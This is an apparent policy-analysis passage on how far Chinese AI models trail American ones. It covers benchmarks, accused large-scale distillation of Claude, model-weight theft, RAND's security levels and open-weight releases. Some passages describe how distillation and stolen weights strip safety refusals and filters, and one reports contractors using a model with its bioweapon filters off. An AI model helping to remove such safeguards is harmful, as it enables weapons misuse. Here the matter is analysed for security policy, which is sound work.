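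AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It also warns that the 2026 figures don't show whether open models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large advances in April.

Evidence of how fast software know-how spreads came in September, from a test in which Anthropic gave several models 100 tasks that involve exploiting flaws in compiled programs. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 percent of its attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 percent, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). GLM-5.3 was out by 21 August, so Z.ai, a Chinese company, had come close to Mythos on this one test in less than five months. But with success rates this low, the difference between the two models is hard to measure.

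By late November the overall gap may have been widening again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that the gap could reach nine months as renting chips and distilling models become harder. The nine-month figure is a trade-press forecast.

### Why benchmark scores may understate the gap

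AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it eight months behind the leading American models (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results put it about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and some of them used unpublished questions.

| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
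|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PortBench (software engineering) | Unpublished | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Mostly unpublished | 46% | 63% | 79% |

One explanation for the pattern is that developers train their models to do well on the public tests. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers plausibly do more of this. But scores on the public tests in the table are also close to the maximum. When every model scores above 90 percent, a much better one can score only slightly higher, even if nobody has trained on the questions. Both effects make the follower look closer to the leader than it is, and they can't be separated using the scores alone.

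CAISI's overall scale avoids some of this, because it estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. A lead of 400 points means that a model's odds of solving a given task are ten times as high:

odds ratio = 10^(difference / 400)

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

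The choice of tests also explains much of the disagreement about Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited Kimi K3's first place in a ranking of models that build web pages. On a popular index that gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, compared with four to five months on Epoch AI's index.

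A week after Kimi K3's release, a joint test by the British and American governments' institutes found it well behind the best American models at cyberattacks. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's software, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws. These results are preliminary and, like the website ranking, cover one field.

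Public scores also leave out models that companies haven't released. Anthropic employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, according to scaling01. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but they usually release them quickly.

Good scores don't guarantee that a model is useful. Cloutier and colleagues claim, surely with some exaggeration, that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. By contrast, they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. If they are right, Chinese companies took longer to catch up in useful work than R1's scores suggested.

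At least one bias is in the opposite direction. AISI didn't adjust its setup to get the best performance from each open model, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

### What spreads more slowly

Some methods help a company more if it has more chips. The Transformer's advantage over earlier designs grows with the amount of compute used in training, so a small company gains less from adopting it than a large one. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI doubts that copying others' methods can make up for a gap that large, but describes its evidence as limited.

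Even a company that learned a leader's method on the day of release would have to train a new model, which might take three months, while the leader kept improving. It would also have to find out what works on its own systems. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. This suggests that they need trial and error despite public knowledge, although some of the experiments may be original research.

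Laboratory skill, like factory skill, is partly tacit, but nobody has measured how much that slows a follower down. R1 suggests that a strong team can work out a lot on its own. Meta's experience suggests that a company can also acquire the skill by hiring. In 2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and other competitors, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million. Its next major model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, 2.6 points below GPT-5.4 Pro. At 14 points a year, that is a lag of about two months. But Meta already had plenty of chips and a large research staff, and a company without them might have gained much less from the same people.

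## What does distillation transfer?

A rival that can't hire a leader's researchers can still become a customer, ask the leader's model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. This kind of distillation gives the rival training data for the skills it asks about, but not the leader's weights or safeguards, and it helps little in finding new methods. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling on a huge scale. The accusations are probably right, but the public evidence suggests that distillation is one of several reasons for China's progress and not the main one.

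### From probabilities to text

Distillation began as a way to make models smaller. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Suppose the teacher sorts pictures. It gives each possible label *i* a score z_i and turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

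T is called the temperature. It is normally 1, and a higher value spreads the probabilities more evenly. If a picture of a dog scores 6 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and −1 for "car", the probabilities at T = 1 are 95.2, 4.7 and 0.1 percent. At T = 3 they are 68, 25 and 7 percent.

A person would label an image of a dog only as "dog", but the teacher's probabilities also show that this dog looks much more like a cat than a car. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) explains that even very small probabilities contain much of what the teacher has learned. A higher temperature makes them large enough to affect the student.

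Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a loss with two parts:

L = α × T² × H(p_teacher(T), p_student(T)) + (1 − α) × H(y, p_student(1))

H(p, q) = −Σ_i p_i log q_i is the cross-entropy, which for a given p is smallest when q equals p. The first term rewards the student for matching the teacher's probabilities, and the second rewards it for giving the correct label y. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. The factor T² compensates for higher temperatures, which weaken the first term's effect on the student's weights. At T = 3, that effect would otherwise shrink to about a ninth of its size at T = 1. The second term helps because a small student can't match the teacher exactly, and this term shifts its errors towards the correct answer.

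A language model makes the same calculation for every token, meaning a word or part of a word, that it might write next. Companies can use this method on their own models because they can see all the probabilities. An outside customer usually sees only the finished text, so the 2015 method isn't possible through a public interface, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

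A rival with only the text first chooses prompts in the area it wants to improve, such as repairing software. It sends them to the teacher, throws out bad answers (for example, by running the code) and trains the student to reproduce the rest, one token at a time:

L = −Σ_t log p_student(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here x is the prompt and y_t is the *t*-th token of the teacher's answer. Developers use the same loss to train on text that people wrote. Each answer shows only the tokens the teacher sampled, not the probabilities it gave to the alternatives. With unlimited answers, a student would learn those probabilities too, as if it had matched them directly at T = 1, but the rival has to collect every answer.

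A student model learns more from answers that include the teacher's reasoning, because they show the steps as well as the result. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, American companies usually hide the full reasoning, which makes it a prime target for distillation.

Developers often follow distillation with reinforcement learning, which works only if the student sometimes succeeds. Under GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail. If the student solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6 percent of 16-answer groups will contain a correct answer. If distilled examples first raise its success rate to one in ten, 81 percent of groups will contain at least one.

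The teacher can also grade the student's answers or write new problems for it. Lambert says most distillation is fairly benign work like this, where a model cleans and refines existing data.

Chinese researchers have described the practice openly. In November 2024 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, used another OpenAI model to translate them, and made 10,750 bilingual training examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found this and similar cases, which it reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

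### The accusations and the replies

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from American models for distillation, The News reports. Google also reported distillation attempts on its services. Anthropic gave the most detailed account, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner runs a research centre on AI and security at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

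On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with almost 25,000 accounts and more than 28.8 million exchanges, in a letter described in Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). In September it extended the accusation to seven Chinese developers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Several of the September figures below come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

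| Date of accusation | Developer | Period | Exchanges | Tokens, at 2,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Not given | 150,000 | 0.3 billion |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Not given | 3.4 million | 7 billion |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Not given | 13 million | 26 billion |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 58 billion |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 302 billion |
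| September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 46 billion |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 24 billion |
| September 2026 | Z.ai | June to July | 3.4 million | 7 billion |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so the figures can't simply be added together. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also used some of the traffic to serve their own customers, passing customers' requests to Claude and showing them its answers. This would also have given the two companies realistic tasks, with solutions, to train on.

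The US government made the same accusation on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named the five companies in the table and StepFun. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop quotes their conclusion that distillation forms "the core" of the companies' development strategy.

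The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters in February (Babu, *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*), and neither did Alibaba in September (Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's improvement and credits changes to the model's design. China's embassy in Washington called a similar White House claim in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In private talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property.

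Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, other firms that saw the same activity. Its February post describes this evidence but omits the records, so outsiders can't check the counts. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. Still, three American companies and several government agencies have reached similar conclusions, and Toner considers the evidence that Chinese companies distil American models strong.

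It is less clear whether the Chinese companies broke the law. Distillation itself is legal, and the American companies mainly complain of violations of their terms of service.

*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reports that a team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude, and that DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its developer. This is weak evidence of deliberate copying, because a model can learn such statements from AI-written text on the internet.

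### Why a small share of the data can matter

If the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2 percent of the 15 trillion a large model might train on. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, or 1 to 3 percent. The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, which would be 2.5 percent at 2,000 tokens each. The least certain part of all these estimates is the length of an exchange. A coding session may send the same long file many times, which adds tokens but little new information.

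Most of the 15 trillion tokens are for pretraining, in which a model learns language and general knowledge from text. Distilled answers mostly go into post-training, in which developers teach the model particular tasks using far less data. Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert helped build, used about 20 billion tokens of worked examples. The 32 billion tokens would exceed that set, and Lambert thinks a set ten times as large as Olmo 3's would be reasonable.

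The February figures differ greatly between companies. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges were about 16 times the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used in the last stages of training R1. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than a fifth of those 800,000 examples, so Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. The September report weakens that argument, since DeepSeek allegedly made 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July.

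Distilled examples can also replace expensive human work. American developers pay firms such as Mercor for solutions written by experts in mathematics, medicine and other fields. Chinese companies could hire experts too, but collecting a model's answers is quicker and cheaper.

The training itself needs few chips. As a rule of thumb, it takes six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use. If a model uses 40 billion parameters at a time, 1,000 H100s, each running at a typical 400 trillion operations a second, would process 32 billion tokens in a little over five hours. They would need 104 days for 15 trillion tokens. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so export controls also limit distillation. This argument is only partly convincing, because the student needs little computing to learn from the answers, and the teacher's owner supplies the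 computing that produces them. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute, because buying answers is easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

### Is distillation the main reason for China's progress?

A US official told Reuters that Washington believes large-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. According to Just Security, Brookings has observed that distillation may partly explain how Chinese companies get close to the American leaders with far less compute. Toner thinks other factors are at least as important.

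Lambert doesn't consider distillation crucial to Chinese companies' post-training. He expects it to help most where a developer has little training material of its own. But adding another model's answers can unexpectedly make the student model worse, so using them well is a research problem. The best models also depend increasingly on large-scale reinforcement learning, where most of the computing goes into generating the student's own attempts. Another model's answers can't replace these attempts, because the student has to learn from its own mistakes.

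A developer can even start reinforcement learning without a teacher's examples, as DeepSeek did with mathematics problems on the way to R1. If the model rarely succeeds at first, the developer can still improve it by using more compute to generate many attempts and training on the correct ones. After that, progress depends on varied problems and a reliable way to check solutions, both of which each developer has to build itself.

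However, DeepSeek's starting model had learned from an internet that already contained many AI-written answers, so other models may have had some influence on it. Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. Good examples and a strong model to grade attempts should be worth more in areas where correct answers are harder to recognise.

Toner points out that public information doesn't show how large a boost distillation gives. American companies can also lose secrets to hackers and to their own staff, so a narrower gap doesn't by itself show that distillation was the cause.

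### The delay of GLM-5.5

One way to measure the effect of distillation would be to stop it, and American companies have been trying to do so. Anthropic detects suspicious patterns of use with software, shares warning signs with other companies, checks new account holders more carefully, and is working on ways to make its answers less useful for training. Toner warns that such measures can also affect legitimate customers. Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to block distillation completely while a company sells access to its best models.

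The defences may have had some effect by November 2026. Z.ai missed its planned release that month of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. Z.ai did not immediately respond.

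This claim comes from one anonymous source, and "partly" could mean a little or a lot. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the company's previous models, and a model that much larger could be late for many other reasons.

Z.ai still hoped to release it by the end of the year, so all the causes together had delayed it by no more than about two months. The same source said that new American limits on renting chips abroad could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses all access to overseas computing. The companies differ, and Moonshot was describing a worst case, but both expect a longer delay from losing access to chips than Z.ai had so far had from losing access to a teacher model.

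In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings expects defences against distillation to affect post-training, and so the smaller updates between flagships, while he expects limits on compute to affect the flagships' pretraining. Z.ai's releases don't fit this account neatly. The company released an update, GLM-5.4, a few days before the Reuters report, while its flagship was late.

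The Chinese companies have also switched to other models to learn from. Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to use, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026). Anthropic says Z.ai gave up trying to copy the cyber skills of Anthropic's most advanced model, Fable, because its defences were too strong, and switched to the older Opus 4.6, which would be a weaker teacher. The GLM-5.5 delay therefore shows, at most, what happens when two companies improve their defences, not how Chinese developers would do with no American models to learn from.

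### What the student doesn't get

A student model learns mainly what its developer asks about. If MiniMax collects millions of examples of Claude writing software, its model should improve much more at writing software than at biology. The model's general knowledge still comes from its own pretraining. Toner stresses that distillation can't "steal" a model wholesale, because it only speeds up or replaces some steps in building another one.

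Safeguards mostly don't transfer. A distiller asks for useful answers and throws away refusals, so the student's training data contains few refusals of dangerous requests. Separate programs that screen requests and answers stay on the servers of the teacher's developer. Anthropic warns that distilled models could therefore help people build biological weapons or attack computer systems. The student's developer can add its own safeguards, but these may be weaker, and other people can remove them if the developer publishes the model's weights.

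Distillation also leaves out much of what a developer needs to make the next advance. The teacher's answers don't include its training data, the practice problems and checking programs its developer built, or a record of failed experiments. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who used o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

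But a student model can surpass its teacher. Lambert gives the example of Claude Sonnet, which was at one time better than Anthropic's larger Opus, and he attributes this largely to distillation from Opus. A Chinese company that combines distilled data with good reinforcement learning could in principle overtake the American model it learned from, though by then the American company may well have a better one. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

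A rival can also ask the teacher model for help with research. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to build training infrastructure and to study model designs and reinforcement learning. Alibaba would be using those answers directly instead of training on them, so this isn't distillation in the strict sense. It could become more valuable than distillation as models get better at AI research, because it helps with research skill, which distillation doesn't transfer.

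### Factories, police and the military

Beijing encourages distillation mainly because small models are cheaper to run. In January 2026 eight government agencies published a plan for AI in manufacturing that supports distillation for industrial use. The plan contains no instruction for companies to copy American models. A small model with one or two useful skills can run on modest hardware inside a factory, which partly makes up for a shortage of advanced chips.

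Armies and police forces want small models for similar reasons. Cheung describes how members of a Chinese military unit distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarise code almost as well. Researchers at Xidian University, working with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, used OpenAI's InstructGPT to generate eight answers to each question and corrected the weaker ones by hand. They reported that this greatly improved their own model. Researchers at the North University of China distilled Claude into a text classifier and proposed using it to monitor social media.

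Most of the police and surveillance research that Cheung found seems to start from Chinese models. Engineers at the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, for example, distilled security models to run on processors inside street cameras, where the models can pick out faces in a crowd in poor light. Some of the Chinese teacher models may have learned from American models, but nobody can say how much of a camera's accuracy comes from American models.

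Most of these papers describe experiments or proposals, so they are better evidence of interest than of use in the field. Three of Cheung's endnotes, including the one about Claude, also seem to be attached to the wrong claims. Chinese journals often publish military research a year or two after it is done, which is one reason so much of it involves old models such as GPT-3.5. Newer projects may be more capable, and the people running them have good reason not to publish.

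## What does a rival gain from stolen or openly released weights?

A rival that has a model's weights already has the finished product, so it doesn't need to distil the model. It can run the model without the owner's permission, remove the safeguards and train it further. But it doesn't get the chips to serve many users, the methods that produced the model, or the next version. Stolen weights are therefore probably more useful to an intelligence service, which can do a lot with a few dozen chips, than to a national economy, which would need hundreds of thousands. Nobody has publicly confirmed that a rival state has stolen a leading company's closed weights. Chinese companies have openly released the weights of many of their best models, although some became more cautious in 2026.

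### What the weights allow

According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, to use a model, someone who has its weights needs only its architecture (how its calculations fit together) and computing power for inference. An outsider might be able to work out the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Training a model costs far more. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

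A company that sells access to a model can screen requests, keep records and close accounts, but not when the model runs on somebody else's computers. The new holder can also undo the training that taught the model to refuse dangerous requests, as Thiergart (2025) warned in *Security*. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which aims to secure AI data centres against the most capable state hackers.

A rival with the weights can train the model further on material it would never send to an American company, such as secret documents. It can also use the model's outputs to train other models, which works much better than using a model behind an online interface. The rival can see the full reasoning and the probability of every possible token, so it can use the original 2015 method of distillation, which trains one model to match another's probabilities. The owner can't detect the millions of queries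 or cut off access.

Stolen or openly released weights don't contain the training data or the know-how that a rival needs to make the next model. That know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). In some ways, this makes it harder to protect. Thiergart points out that a valuable secret can be a couple of lines of code, which a spy can remember.

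### How many chips it takes to use them

Running a model requires enough chips to hold its weights in memory. GLM-5.2's weights take up 753 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone need ten chips. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and servers usually hold eight chips, so 16 chips in two servers is a realistic minimum. At roughly $30,000 each, the chips would cost about half a million dollars. A model with 3 trillion parameters, like GLM-5.5, would need 38 H100s for its weights and perhaps 48 in practice, which is consistent with Sastry and colleagues' estimate that one copy may need a few dozen chips.

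How many more chips a large service needs depends on how much its users ask for. DeepSeek published figures for 24 hours in February 2025, when an average of about 1,800 chips ran its two main models. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. They read 608 billion tokens that day and wrote 168 billion, or about 93 million per chip. Dividing other workloads by that rate gives a rough idea of the hardware they need:

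| Use | Tokens written a day | Chips, for a model like DeepSeek's | Chips, for a model four times as demanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 agents working day and night for an intelligence service | 1.7 billion | About 20 | About 75 |
| Chat service with 10 million users, at 5,000 tokens each | 50 billion | 540 | 2,200 |
| 50 million workers, each with an agent that works seven hours a day | 25 trillion | 270,000 | 1.1 million |

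An agent here is a copy of the model that carries out tasks by itself and writes 20 tokens a second, about the speed DeepSeek's users got. The last column covers the possibility that a leading closed model needs more computing per token than DeepSeek's model did.

These estimates could easily be off by several times. Agents read more text for every token they write than chat users do, which raises the number of chips needed, while newer chips and better software lower it. If all 50 million workers used their agents during the same seven hours, they would need more than three times as many chips. But the workers need about 14,000 times as many chips as the intelligence service, and no plausible error would close that gap. The workers' 1.1 million chips also exceed Huawei's estimated output for 2026, even though 50 million people are only about one in 15 Chinese workers.

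In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Lennart Heim of RAND explains how a shortage of chips compounds. A company that can serve only 1 million users instead of 10 million has less revenue and data for developing its next model. Stolen weights don't solve this problem, because the company no longer needs chips to train the stolen model but still needs them to serve customers.

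An intelligence service has other reasons to value a stolen model more than a business does. It can keep the copy secret, whereas a company that sold a stolen model to the public would risk sanctions, and the owner might recognise the model from its answers. A stolen model is also a bigger improvement for the service over those it could download for free, such as Kimi K3, which was well behind the best American models at cyberattacks in the British and American test of July 2026. For most business tasks the gap matters less. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist interviewed in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), thinks 98 percent of customers wouldn't pay 10 to 20 times more for a slightly better model.

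The economy could still gain indirectly if a company used the stolen model to train smaller models that need fewer chips, or ran copies of it to do AI research. A moderate number of chips may be most useful for research, though even there Heim expects the side with ten times the computing power to have ten times as many AI "employees".

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, and defined five security levels based on which attackers each level should probably stop.

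| Level | Attackers | Examples | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who aim at nobody in particular | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Individual professionals, and capable groups attacking a low-priority target | Not specified |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 2 |
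| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Intelligence agencies, in operations that the top states can run more than 100 times a year | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations such a state cares about most | 8 |

Higher security levels cost much more, partly because they make ordinary work harder. At SL3, staff can use the weights only through software designed to prevent copying. At SL5, a company must keep the weights on a completely isolated network, except for those in use by customers. But companies earn money by connecting models to the internet, and Thiergart considers it an open question whether a company could serve customers at all at SL5. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

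The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought RAND's SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's best hackers. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said a company can't protect the weights without cutting that number to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

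AI companies don't announce which level they have reached, so the two estimates here are outsiders' judgements rather than audits. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might be starting on SL4, and that some were much further behind. In 2026, Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3. If both are right, security improved by about one level in a year but still wouldn't stop a determined state.

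The companies' published plans don't settle the question. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security in line with SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what a model can do. AI Lab Watch, which reviews AI companies' safety plans, says the company would apply SL4 at about the point where AI does nearly all AI research without people. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, noted that the framework doesn't specify the measures for each level. Google DeepMind said this was because it expects the measures to change substantially. AI Lab Watch thought OpenAI's plan read like SL2 or slightly better.

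Anthropic's 2026 policy names SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry, as the blogger Zvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critic argues that weights are at most as safe as the data centres that hold them. Anthropic had earlier promised to withstand corporate spies, including those working for the companies that host its models, and the critic doubts that it could. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied to the post, but the critic wasn't sure what to make of it.

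Several groups are trying to make SL5 possible. Thiergart's task force wants American companies to have that option by 2028. In an essay for IFP, a Washington think tank, members of RAND's team have proposed a national programme to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is a first attempt to set out the requirements for a data centre.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

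RAND found at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA online soon after the company began sharing it with selected researchers. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a model approaching GPT-4's performance had leaked. But Meta had already given LLaMA to outsiders, and Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models. Neither case shows that a foreign state broke into a closely guarded system.

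The security failures that leading companies have since admitted did not involve weights. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messages and obtained private information about its technology, according to Attack Surface AI. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at its suppliers were using models without permission. They had access to one of these, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic said it contained the problem within 90 minutes of finding out and that nobody had taken any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

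The difference is important. The contractors lost the model when Anthropic cut them off, whereas a thief with the weights would still have it.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many of RAND's national security experts said that the public never heard about the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of. A thief would have no reason to announce a success, and a victim might not notice the theft or might keep quiet about it. A stolen model would also be easy to hide if an agency used it only for its own work. The best evidence against large-scale theft is probably that Chinese companies' models have trailed American ones by months in so many tests, which would be unlikely if those companies regularly had the newest American weights. But this lag provides little evidence about whether an intelligence agency has a copy.

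Protecting weights from theft would matter less if rivals could download an equally good model. Thiergart thinks security would still matter if China caught up, because a rival could sabotage a model instead of copying it.

### Why companies give weights away

A developer can't take back published weights, because other people will have put copies online and on their own servers. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* explains that a government order to withdraw a published model would therefore have no practical effect. A government can only influence later releases, for example by requiring developers to limit a model before publishing it.

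Most Chinese companies accepted this because they wanted attention and users. In 2023 and 2024 their models were worse than the best American ones, and free weights gave people a reason to try them, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, the rest of the Chinese industry spent the year trying to match it. Some developers also believe in openness for its own sake. Graylin adds that programmers around the world test and improve an open model without being on the developer's payroll.

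Free weights also put pressure on competitors' prices. Any data-centre operator can run an open model, so operators compete until the price is close to the cost of the computing. Companies that sell closed models then have to charge less or offer noticeably better models. Graylin says the Chinese models sell for about a tenth of the price of leading American ones. Open models may have limited how much American companies can charge, but so far customers have kept paying for the best models, and Anthropic's revenue has continued to grow.

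The same competition makes it hard for the developer to earn money from its own model. According to ChinaTalk, this is the main reason some Chinese companies have started to keep models closed. Gulf investors have put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Chinese government has praised open source but hasn't given it much money.

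The Chinese government has its own reasons for liking open models. They can spread abroad without an export licence and give China influence, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* explains. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. The next day Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing, but in the same speech he called for AI to stay secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance openness and control.

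Publishing a model's weights may help a rival with more chips more than it helps the publisher's own side. Whoever has the most chips can run the most copies, and American companies have far more chips than Chinese ones. An American start-up can download a Chinese model, adapt it and serve more customers with it than its developer can. This may be one reason the American government hasn't fully welcomed Chinese open models. In July 2026 President Trump threatened to block access to Chinese models, though his administration's stated complaint was that Chinese companies had copied American technology.

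### How far Chinese models have spread

Chinese companies supply nearly all current open language models, according to Transpacifica, and Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most downloaded. Governments have paid for products built on Chinese models. Rakuten AI 3.0, released in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, received money from a Japanese government programme. People who looked at its configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. Abeja, another Japanese company, used Qwen for a model that the government helped fund, and Singapore's national model, Sea-Lion, also uses Qwen. These examples show that rich countries rely on Chinese models for some important projects, but not how much of the world's AI use depends on them.

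In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion piece in The Straits Times, Catherine Thorbecke warns that cutting off access to China's open AI could devastate start-ups and research institutions abroad. She wrote it after China's Commerce Ministry proposed new export controls on AI in October. She thinks Beijing is making clear that it could cut off access, though it isn't doing so.

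I think withholding new open-weight models would be a much weaker weapon than withholding rare earths. Carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks, but Rakuten could keep using DeepSeek V3 for as long as it has computers to run it. It would lose only the improvements in later versions. Those matter in a field that moves this quickly, so Rakuten would have to find another supplier within a year or so, and it might have to pay for a closed American model.

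### Who opened and who closed in 2026

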